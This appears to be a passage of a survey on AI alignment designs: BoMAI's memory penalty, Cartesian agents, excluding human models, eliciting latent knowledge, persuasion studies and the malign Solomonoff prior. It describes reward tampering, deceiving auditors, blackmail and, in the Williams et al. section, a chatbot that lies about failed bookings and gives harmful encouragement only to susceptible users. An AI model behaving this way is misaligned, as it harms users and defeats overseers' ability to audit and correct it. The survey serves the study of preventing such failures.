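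Each world-model in their design is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes its predicted observations and rewards on an output tape. For working memory it has an unlimited tape and a short one with only ℓ cells. The machine alternates between two phases:

- In the *episode phase*, it can read actions and write predictions, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. Its only working tape is the short one.
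- In the *inter-episode phase*, it can use the unlimited tape but can't write any predictions.

This arrangement suits a given-reward model, which only has to track the room during an episode and can compute what has happened elsewhere between episodes, when memory is unrestricted. A stored-reward model must write down the reward during the episode. If that reward depends on what the operator will do after leaving, the model must use the short tape to simulate his behaviour outside and its effect on the computer.

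The prior then penalizes world-models according to the length of their short tape. A world-model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, so each additional cell multiplies the weight by β. Suppose β is 0.9 and the stored-reward model needs 100 more cells than the given-reward model. The extra cells multiply its weight by 0.9^100, or about 2.7 × 10^-5, so if the two models are otherwise equal, the given-reward model starts about 37,600 times as probable. This ratio stays the same as long as their predictions agree, however many episodes BoMAI completes.

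The penalty is more effective because BoMAI plans using only its most probable model. An agent that averaged over all its models would still give the stored-reward model a small weight, and might tamper whenever the given-reward model predicted no loss of reward from doing so.

This is still a prior penalty rather than a hard exclusion. The proof that BoMAI eventually performs as well as its mentor requires the true environment to be in the model class. The penalty leaves it there, along with the stored-reward model. If a hardware fault started changing stored rewards, the stored-reward model might begin to predict better. With an advantage of 1.5 to 1 on each observation, it would overcome the penalty of 2.7 × 10^-5 after 26 observations, and BoMAI would then switch to it completely. The safety proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

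*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refined the β penalty on memory. A Turing machine also stores information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one memory cell. Under the earlier penalty, a model could therefore have kept part of its picture of the outside world in its states without being penalized for it. The 2021 version penalizes a machine with ℓ tape cells and S states as if it used ℓ + log₂ S cells, so 1,024 states count as ten extra cells.

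### Benign world-models and the theorem

Cohen and colleagues had to relate a program's outputs to events in the world before they could prove anything about which models survive. They define a *feature* as any real-world quantity with a value between 0 and 1. A world-model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the values the feature would really take. A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature that does not causally depend on outside events affected by BoMAI's actions in the current episode.

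"The reward the operator entered" is a feature of the right kind because he enters it before he can leave. "The number in the memory cell after the operator has gone home" is not, because BoMAI's messages could influence what he does at home, which could change the number. A model can also fail to be benign because it matches nothing recognisable in the world.

The safety result depends on the paper's Space Requirements Assumption, under which any non-benign world-model that is accurate enough uses more memory within an episode than the true world-model does. The intuition is that every accurate model has to represent the room, and a non-benign one also has to represent some of the outside world. The standard of accuracy is demanding because it covers the model's predictions about the whole future, given the actions BoMAI will actually take.

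From this, Cohen and colleagues derived the Eventual Benignity theorem:

As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign world-models approaches 1.

In the proof, the most probable world-model eventually becomes accurate in the demanding sense because the true model is in the class. If β is small enough, then from some episode onwards the most probable model also very probably uses no more memory than the true one. By assumption, any accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. So after some episode, the model that BoMAI plans with is very probably benign, and a plan to gain power outside the room has no value under a benign model.

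### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem does not establish a time by which BoMAI becomes safe, and Cohen and colleagues offered only informal reasons to think it would not be dangerous before then. BoMAI could learn quickly, perhaps in episodes led by the mentor, that it gets no more reward after opening the door. They expected it to learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but the theorem does not cover the order in which BoMAI learns these two things.

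Choosing β is also difficult. The proof treats all the models that use more memory than the true one as a single rival. The chance that the evidence keeps favouring this rival by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c. To be 99% sure of the result, a designer therefore needs the true model to start with at least 100 times the rival's total weight. Suppose each model's weight is β^ℓ multiplied by a factor v for its program, with the values of v adding up to 1. The true model then starts with v(1 − β)/β times the rival's weight. When β is 0.9, this ratio is v/9, which is always below 1, so the proof guarantees nothing. If v were one in a million, the designer would need a β of about 10^-8. Nobody could calculate the right β in advance, because it depends on the value of v for the true program, which is unknown. BoMAI compares individual models rather than one combined rival, so a larger β might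 work in practice, but the theorem would not apply to it.

A very small β also makes learning slower. The true model needs enough memory to represent a room with a person in it, and the prior reduces a model's starting weight by a factor of β for each cell of memory. Cohen and colleagues' limit on how often BoMAI calls on its mentor is inversely proportional to the true model's starting weight. If β is 10^-8, each cell that the true model needs makes that limit 100 million times higher. The mentor's help still becomes rare eventually, but that could take an absurdly long time. BoMAI is impractical anyway, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over, but a practical approximation would face the same trade-off between safety and speed of learning.

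The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from the OpenAI Gym Leaderboard, a public ranking of reinforcement learning programs. For each task, they found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median. They then compared the width of its largest hidden layer, which they used as a measure of memory, with the number of variables that describe the task.

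| Task | Variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| LunarLander-v2 | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous-v2 | 8 | 128 |
| BipedalWalker-v2 | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore-v2 | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks tended to have wider networks, but the two walking tasks have the same number of variables and their networks differ in width by a factor of four. Programmers also chose the widths, which may be far from the minimum that a task requires. Cohen and colleagues presented the data as a sign that researchers could test the assumption, and said that it did not settle the matter. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no such data.

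The assumption itself is also open to doubt. A rival model only has to be right about what BoMAI actually does, whereas the true model has to be right about everything BoMAI might do. The rival could save memory by modeling only crudely the situations in the room that never arise, and use that memory for a rough model of the outside world. Whether it could ever save enough is an open question. Section 1's distinction between coarse and detailed causal models matters here, because a memory penalty falls most heavily on detailed simulations, and a plan to tamper may need only a coarse model.

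The guarantee also depends on the room, because BoMAI's prior works only if the builders have first made the benign model true. If information could leak out and back during an episode, BoMAI's messages could affect outside events that in turn affected its reward. The true world-model would then be non-benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption would be false, because the true model can't use more memory than itself. A household assistant is always in roughly this position. It can reach the panel, the network and the householder while it is still collecting ratings, so an accurate model of the kitchen includes ways to tamper. A penalty on that model would at best delay its discovery.

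Even a system with a benign model can exploit errors in the operator's judgement. If he decides the reward, a convincing wrong answer earns as much as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues thought people could safely fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They took blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. They argued that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through him, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left. This works only if he can recognise which of his actions would carry out the threat.

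### Cartesian agents

Some agents cannot represent certain facts about themselves, however a designer weights their hypotheses. The standard example is the idealised agent AIXI, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes as a Cartesian dualist. AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world, sending actions in and getting observations back, and treats its rule for choosing actions as something nothing in the world can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not think that the game is simulating him.

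Every hypothesis that AIXI can consider has the form "after these actions, these observations will follow". This rules out every hypothesis of the form "this event will change the program that chooses my actions".

A Cartesian household assistant could still learn to avoid many mistakes. If it spills the soup and gets a 1, it can learn not to spill soup. But it can't learn from experience to avoid wrecking its own processor, because it would be unable to learn afterward. It could represent the idea that its observations will go blank after a heavy pan falls on its casing, but its past observations have always continued, and a simple hypothesis would predict that they will keep doing so. Researchers call this the anvil problem, since such an agent may see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head.

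The assistant would also misjudge any change to its program. Suppose an update would make it salt everything heavily. The assistant would assume that its present program will go on choosing its actions, so it would see no reason to avoid the update. It would also see no benefit in a repair. This indifference has some appeal, because a system that can't represent an edit to its goals has no reason to resist one, but it also has no reason to protect its goals from accidental corruption.

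Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* describes the project of removing this blind spot. A naturalized reasoner would treat itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about. To do so, it would need *bridge hypotheses*, which link its internal representations to physical things. For the household assistant, "my reward is the number in this memory cell" is a bridge hypothesis. A designer who solved naturalized induction would therefore have built a learner that takes the stored-reward model seriously from the start. Bensinger lists as an open question how diverse such a reasoner's hypotheses should be, including both the minimum and the maximum.

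Removing the Cartesian boundary is also mathematically awkward. Wyeth and Hutter studied what may be the most direct way to do it, an agent called joint AIXI, which explains its own actions with the same kinds of program it uses for its observations. They tested it in an environment where the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule. An adversary would have to pick those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one. They found that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness.

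Other researchers have gone further by using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. An agent with such an oracle can be in its own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the oracle with a new component, a "reflective universal inductor", to build such a class. Wyeth and Hutter consider the oracle version of AIXI an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. They also think it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

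### Planned and unplanned tampering

A Cartesian agent can still plan to tamper with its reward. AIXI's world model leaves out its own decision rule but includes the panel, the wires and the person pressing the keys. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". This is computable, so AIXI can consider it, and if it is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some course of action would then let AIXI seize control of the key, AIXI would find it and follow it. The Cartesian boundary doesn't prevent tampering because it keeps the hypotheses that make the reward mechanism a target. It does remove the hypotheses that would make an agent careful with its own hardware, so the agent might even wreck its own program while trying to alter a memory cell on the same computer.

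One variant of BoMAI in the 2021 paper blocks a tampering plan by leaving out the causal link the plan would need. The variant is meant to make the system inform the operator instead of merely convincing him. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability he gives it. BoMAI also receives a log of which earlier events occurred, and its objective is for the operator's probabilities to match the log well. The simplest way to cheat would be to rig the log, but BoMAI cannot plan this because all its hypotheses treat the log as a sequence that continues regardless of what it does.

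The protection covers only that link. Cohen and colleagues note that without the sealed room, the system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction. This would raise its score without changing the log, so a designer who relies on cutting links has to find every one that matters.

Even when the right link is cut, the system can still tamper with its feedback without recognising that it is doing so. Suppose the household assistant has only hypotheses in which a number reaches the log because the householder chose it. One evening, the assistant brushes against the panel while carrying a tray, and a 5 appears. The assistant has to explain the 5 by something she liked, and the most noticeable thing about that evening may be that it carried the tray close to the wall. It does so again the next day, and another 5 appears. Before long it is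 pressing the key at every meal, believing that she enjoys the way it serves. A learner with the stored-reward model in its class could work out that its contact with the panel was producing the 5s. Whether it would then stop, tell her or carry on depends on what it is trying to maximise.

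## Excluding detailed models of human minds

An assistant that cannot tamper with the panel may still be able to influence the householder, who is also part of the feedback channel. It could hide the burnt pan before she comes home, or learn that she gives higher ratings after a compliment. Plans like these need a human model, which is any part of a system that predicts human thought, judgement or behaviour. Some researchers have therefore proposed leaving human models out, or allowing only crude ones.

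### The behaviorist genie

On Arbital, a website of reference articles about AI alignment, Yudkowsky described a restricted design he called a behaviorist genie. A genie here is a powerful AI that carries out specific orders. This one could understand physical objects and technology without restriction, but it could model minds only with an approved class of simple models. The name alludes to behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

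For the household assistant, the approved class might contain "she rates salty food low" and "she is less patient on Mondays", but it would exclude any model detailed enough to predict which wording would make her forgive a burnt dinner. This hard exclusion applies only above a certain level of detail.

Yudkowsky thought the restriction might reduce several dangers at once. The system would be worse at deceiving and manipulating its programmers. It would be less likely to commit what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *mindcrime*, for instance by running simulations of people detailed enough to suffer. It would also avoid modelling distant superintelligences, which might gain influence over a system that reasons about them closely. Because the restriction covers AI minds as well as human ones, it might also make it harder for the system to improve itself. A system that was excellent at engineering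 but poor at psychology could still do very important work, so Yudkowsky counted this among the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

He also called it a "very severe restriction". It would block several obvious ways for a system to find out what people value, or even what they mean by an order. The designer would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie, including how to make it accept correction. There might also be no class of human models that is both useful and harmless. In the poker example from section 2, Alice's call fits two opposite motives, and only evidence about how she reached her decision could tell them apart. A behaviorist genie would probably have to do without the hypotheses that this evidence would test.

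### Auditing a system that knows its auditors

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case against human models. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate outcomes, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A human model captures the procedures. A system that optimises hard for approval may therefore satisfy the procedure without producing what people want.

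Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it in isolation on invented data for one city, then on stranger data for others. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now trust the system with the real city depends on whether it models humans.

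To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of the system's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system models only transit, nothing in particular makes its bad designs look good, and reviewers might approve 10% of them. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system also models what reviewers look for and makes its bad designs look as good as the others, reviewers will approve 90% of those too. The probability that an approved design is good is then 50%, the same as before the review.

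Leaving out human models does not fully protect the audit. Engineers who reject a bad design will alter the system and try again, which also selects for designs that fool them. If every version produced bad designs and each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that one would pass within ten attempts would be about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider this selection pressure much weaker, since people apply it a few times between versions, whereas a system with a human model can apply it at every step of its search.

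A more awkward difficulty, which they raise themselves, is that human models are hard to keep out of the task. A transit system is for people, so an AI that designs one has to know something about who will travel and when. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about the person who set it. Independence from the auditors is therefore a matter of degree. A model of commuter traffic is quite different from a model of the auditors' blind spots, and a designer might reasonably allow the first and try to exclude the second.

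A further problem is that a value learner can't correct for its raters' mistakes without knowing about them. If the householder presses 5 without having seen the burnt pan, a learner with no model of her beliefs will conclude that burnt pans don't bother her. For this reason, Lang and Forré (2025) take the opposite approach to Kumar and Garrabrant's. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, they propose modelling what an evaluator believes the system did and using those beliefs to interpret her feedback. The assistant would then treat the 5 as a rating of the clean kitchen she thought she had. But a badly motivated assistant would also learn from this model what she fails to notice.

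### Bugs that depend on what the system knows

A safe design can still fail because somebody implements it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant assume that a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and that a bug will change this dependence in unintended ways. They would rather such an accident did not involve knowledge of human preferences.

In a system that models human minds in detail, a bug could reverse the sign of the objective. A machine accidentally built to maximise solved puzzles without limit would be bad, but one built to minimise human satisfaction may be far worse. Another bug could turn prediction into manipulation, since a system that can accurately predict how people will respond needs only a small change to start choosing actions for the responses they produce. Security failures also become more harmful, because an outsider who wants something from a system that accurately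 holds human values can threaten the things people care about most.

This argument is more about the worst outcomes than the likelihood of disaster. A puzzle-solving machine with no limits and no human model might still do enormous damage while collecting resources, and someone could also threaten its puzzles. The exclusion mostly removes cases where harm is aimed at people because the system knows what they value.

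Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), questioned whether even this would help. Commenting on the behaviorist genie on Arbital, he judged it so unlikely to matter that more urgent problems should come first. He found it hard to imagine researchers more or less controlling an AI but losing control once it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would mean that something was deeply wrong with the system, and that the underlying problem would probably cause trouble some other way. Kumar and Garrabrant would have to reply that the AI's ignorance of people limits how bad the trouble gets, at least for a while.

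### Simulated people and unexpected agents

Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists several ways an AI's own computations could do moral harm. The best available model of a human might be so detailed that it is itself a person. A simulation of an alien civilisation could contain people for the same reason. Some of the AI's own subsystems could also contain people if the most efficient design for them were conscious.

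The number of simulations could become very large, because a planner considers many possibilities for each real person. Suppose the household assistant compares 50 possible dinners and runs 200 detailed simulations of the householder for each, with different moods and appetites. It would create and end 10,000 simulated householders every evening, which would be a moral catastrophe if they were people.

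An efficient predictor might store a probability for each of a person's possible reactions instead of simulating any of them. But even this summary may involve enough person-like computation to matter morally, and nobody knows where the threshold is. Yudkowsky proposed looking for a *nonperson predicate*, a test that classifies a program either as "definitely not a person" or as "don't know". A test that always returns "don't know" would never misclassify a person, but it would forbid every human model. It is much harder to devise a test that safely approves programs complex enough to predict people usefully. A designer also could not safely ask the AI to devise the test, because predicting what people would conclude after long thought about consciousness might require detailed simulations of people thinking.

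Kumar and Garrabrant need only claim that mindcrime is more likely if a system models humans than if it doesn't. Limiting the detail of the models seems well suited to preventing mindcrime. A table of the householder's average rating for each dish is surely not a person, and it could still be quite useful to the assistant. The same limit works less well against manipulation, because "she gives higher ratings after a compliment" may be all the psychology the assistant needs to manipulate her.

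The remaining argument concerns unexpected agents. To predict what a goal-seeking reasoner will do, a system may search a space of programs that contains goal-seeking reasoners, and the program it finds may have its own goals. People are goal-seeking reasoners, so a system that predicts them well runs this risk more often, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought the increase was small. Excluding human models may also add to the risk, because a system that cannot learn from people how to reason has to discover this through a broader search, much as evolution did. Garrabrant later acknowledged that such a search makes unwanted agents more of a problem.

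### What remains without human models

A value learner with no model of humans is close to a contradiction. The formula in section 1 for the probability of a rating includes H, the model of the person, and without H the learner cannot interpret a rating as evidence of what the person values. Kumar and Garrabrant list value learning among the approaches that have human modelling built in. They mostly recommend a different kind of system, which receives a precise task that makes no reference to people, such as proving theorems or controlling an atomic-scale manufacturing process.

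They concede that it's unclear how to get from there to a good future. Someone who owned a perfect theorem prover would still have to decide what to do with it. Turning a vague wish into a precise task is also difficult, because people leave out things they care about. The best-known remedy is to have a machine work out what they meant. Human models may also improve performance if the task is to automate something people do with their minds.

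Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, developed these concessions into a general objection in the comments on the essay. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours that remain as candidates for a system. If the household assistant could run the kitchen in 2^40 ways, its designer would need 40 bits to pick out one. A rule such as "avoid large side effects" might supply five, which leaves 2^35 candidates, or about 34 billion. The most useful system will be the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most bits, and that system will understand people well. A system that avoids human models has fewer bits to work with, which limits how useful it can be.

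The argument is persuasive for cooking dinner but much less so for chess, where the rules fully specify the goal. Shah argued that few of the tasks people would pay for are like chess, so he thought research on avoiding human models would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as strong global coordination or a single group so far ahead that it could accept a weaker system. Christiano had made a similar point about the behaviorist genie, writing that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for safety.

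Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that designers should model humans very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. This counts against the behaviorist genie, which models humans, but only crudely. A crude model of the householder could be accurate enough for the system to find her weaknesses but not accurate enough for it to respect her wishes.

### Overseeing how a system thinks

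When Garrabrant and Shah discussed the subject again in 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for worrying had changed. He now thought that modelling people and manipulating them are "close" chiefly in the sense that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a machine that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a machine that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. An overseer could at least check compliance with a rule against all thinking about people.

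Shah's main reply was that excluding human models also gives up a kind of oversight. People can judge an AI by its results alone, for instance by testing in a simulator whether a bridge it designed stands up. They can also read its reasoning and give feedback on it, which may catch a dangerous line of thought before the AI acts on it. But a system that receives feedback on its reasoning will learn how people judge reasoning, which is itself a human model. A designer who strictly excludes human models must therefore rely on results alone, and the system may come to think in ways nobody understands.

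During the conversation, Shah accepted that feedback on reasoning adds more human information than he had appreciated. He guessed that a physics system would get ten times as much, though he said he had made the number up. He put the increase at around 1% for a sales system, which must know about people anyway. Both men saw the strongest case for exclusion in science and engineering. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that a system can do some useful science without modelling people.

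Their remaining disagreement was about the alternative to science-only AI. They mostly compared it with iterated distillation and amplification, in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers. Shah was optimistic that overseers could keep such a system from manipulating them, and thought a plan based on it was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one based on science-only AI. Garrabrant was dissatisfied with every plan. He saw a risk of poor oversight on one side and manipulation on the other, and wanted somebody to study the neglected one. Shah's estimate depends on his confidence in oversight, so evidence about how easily AI systems fool people is directly relevant to it.

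### Answering honestly or predicting the human answer

A system that models people can also fail without planning to deceive anyone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake without changing the camera image. To forecast the image correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap. The engineers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

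They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the walls.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

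The two agree whenever the person is right. When a clever plan fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

This resembles the choice between the given-reward and stored-reward models in section 3, where ordinary evidence could not separate the good hypothesis from the bad one. Here the problem may be worse, because human errors count in favour of the human simulator, which reproduces them. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong, and the simulator predicts all 1,000 answers with certainty. Under the translator hypothesis, the learner has to treat the ten errors as random slips. If it expects slips 1% of the time, it gives the whole set of answers a probability of 0.99^990 × 0.01^10, or about 5 × 10^-25. The evidence then favours the simulator by roughly 2 × 10^24 to 1, enough to overcome a prior penalty of 2^-80. A real simulator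 would not be perfect, but even a moderately good one would become more probable relative to the translator with every systematic mistake people made.

Designers can try to keep the human model and penalise its misuse. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person can see, so they should vary less with the predictor's internal state than a translator's answers do. One suggestion was therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can vary its answers a great deal without being honest. It can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video, and answer according to that world.

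In 2021 Christiano considered withholding data about people instead. If the system knew nothing about people, it would have no human model to reuse, and translating honestly might become the easiest way to answer questions. He doubted this approach, partly because information would almost certainly leak, since any object people have made reveals something about how they think and which concepts they use. A small leak might be harmless, but it could also help a dishonest reporter without helping the honest translator.

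He also worried about a different dishonest reporter that uses observations to guess how its own picture of the world corresponds to a person's. The training questions already contain enough information to build this reporter, so hiding everything else would not prevent it. More generally, he disliked any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting smarter. He preferred methods that work even when the AI has a good model of people. Still, he granted that hiding information defeats his particular arguments for why the problem is hard, and said he might return to it if everything else failed.

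### Models that find the susceptible user

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained the leading chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, so these systems contain human models even before anyone gives them the goal of pleasing users. Experiments on them can show what happens when human models are not excluded.

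*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to them, and training then reinforced the kinds of reply that got good ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, ticket bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

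Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, because users tended to give it bad ratings when they heard about an error. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

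In the most relevant version, only 2% of the users with personal problems would reward a harmful reply. The background text described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and behaving properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues report that the exact cue was not necessary, since the result held without telling the model that these users were gullible.

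Such a pattern is hard to audit. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user at all. The 2% version scored no differently from the original chatbot on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the experimenters used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

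None of this involved tampering with the record of the ratings. The users really did give a thumbs-up, so a learner restricted to given-reward models, as in section 3, would have had the same incentive. However, the experiment had no comparison system without human models, so we can't tell from it how much excluding them would have helped. This kind of training could also teach a system about people from scratch, since every rating is information about the rater. Another weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose feedback they considered realistic for at least a minority of people, but they did not test the chatbot on real people.

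They also point out a case in which withholding data should help. Paid annotators usually rate replies without revealing anything about themselves, so a model cannot adapt to one annotator's weaknesses, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Withholding details about individuals is much easier than hiding what people have in common, and it removes the targeting that made the 2% result so hard to detect.

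### Persuasion without detailed psychology

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In most of these conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of ordinary online workers, whose best performers received £10. The table compares each group with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

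| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

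These effects had mostly worn off when the experimenters asked again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting influence on opinion, but less so about ratings, which a system collects soon after the conversation.

The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from the volume of what it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, and it made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, the claims fell to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for about 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A designer who removed detailed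 psychological models but left the output unlimited might therefore not remove much of the AI's persuasive power. Limiting output was more effective here, although the limited AI still did as well as the best group of humans.

The experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show that it can persuade people, not that it is inclined to. They do support Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Transit engineers, unlike these survey volunteers, could check the figures before approving a design. But reviewers who judged the city's new transit system mainly by the accompanying arguments would be in much the same position as the volunteers.

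## Excluding hypotheses that contain other reasoning agents

Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about unexpected agents applies to any learner whose hypotheses are programs, whether or not it models people. A program can simulate a world, and that world may contain reasoners with their own goals. If the program predicts the learner's data well, the learner will come to rely on it, and therefore on what those reasoners decide to do. A hypothesis is *malign* if it predicts well until an important moment and then predicts whatever serves another agent's goals. Some researchers have looked for a prior that would give such hypotheses negligible weight.

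### The Solomonoff prior

Most of the debate concerns the Solomonoff prior, also known as the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It gives a probability to every string of symbols. A program that is L bits long has weight 2^-L, as in section 2's simplicity prior, and the probability of a string x is

M(x) = the sum, over all programs whose output begins with x, of 2^-L.

A learner that has seen 0101 predicts the next digit by comparing M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose the shortest program for the first string, "repeat 01 forever", takes 20 bits and the shortest for the second takes 26. If we count only these two programs, the odds that the next digit is 0 are 2^6 to 1, or 64 to 1.

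The model class contains every computable rule, which gives the learner a strong guarantee on its errors. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), when the learner predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. That length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and nobody has found a principled way to choose the language.

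A program's weight doesn't depend on its running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to print its first digit.

### Christiano's argument

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is malign. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent life will appear there and spread.
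2. Some of the inhabitants will want to influence decisions in other universes, and will spend resources on doing so. (Disputed)
3. They can work out where somebody is using a Solomonoff prior to make an important decision, and predict the data that person has seen. (Disputed)
4. They can find and control the part of their own universe that the program reads out as its predictions. (Disputed)
5. The whole program, meaning the simple universe plus the rule for reading it out, is about as short as the best honest program for the same data. (Disputed)

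If all five conditions hold, the learner places much of its confidence in a program whose output the inhabitants control. They can copy the true data for years and then deviate when it suits them.

The fifth premise is less absurd than it sounds, because the honest program may be long even though it seems more direct. For the household assistant's log, it might have to simulate the laws of physics and then pick out one planet, one kitchen and one panel, which takes a long description. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, guessed at the length of the rival program. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a very simple simulated universe, in as little as 6 bytes. Adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading out one cell brings the total to perhaps 16 bytes, and Xu put the plausible range at 10 to 1,000. The size of the starting pattern is a guess, as nobody has shown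 that so small a pattern would produce intelligent life.

The inhabitants also need fewer bits to specify the address of the data. They care only about places where somebody relies on a Solomonoff prior that gives their universe relatively high weight, so they can ignore the insides of stars and every planet without computers. This reduction is called the "anthropic update". Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses would give the malign program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, or between a billion and a trillion to one. No simulated civilisation would try to influence the answer to a question about onion soup, but it might if the householder were about to ask whether to put an AI in charge of her country.

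Xu argued that a program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the inhabitants arrive at the plan by thinking and nobody has to write the switch into the program. Many civilisations with opposite wishes might cancel each other out, but that may not help much if a single very simple universe has most of the weight.

### Whether the inhabitants can find the output

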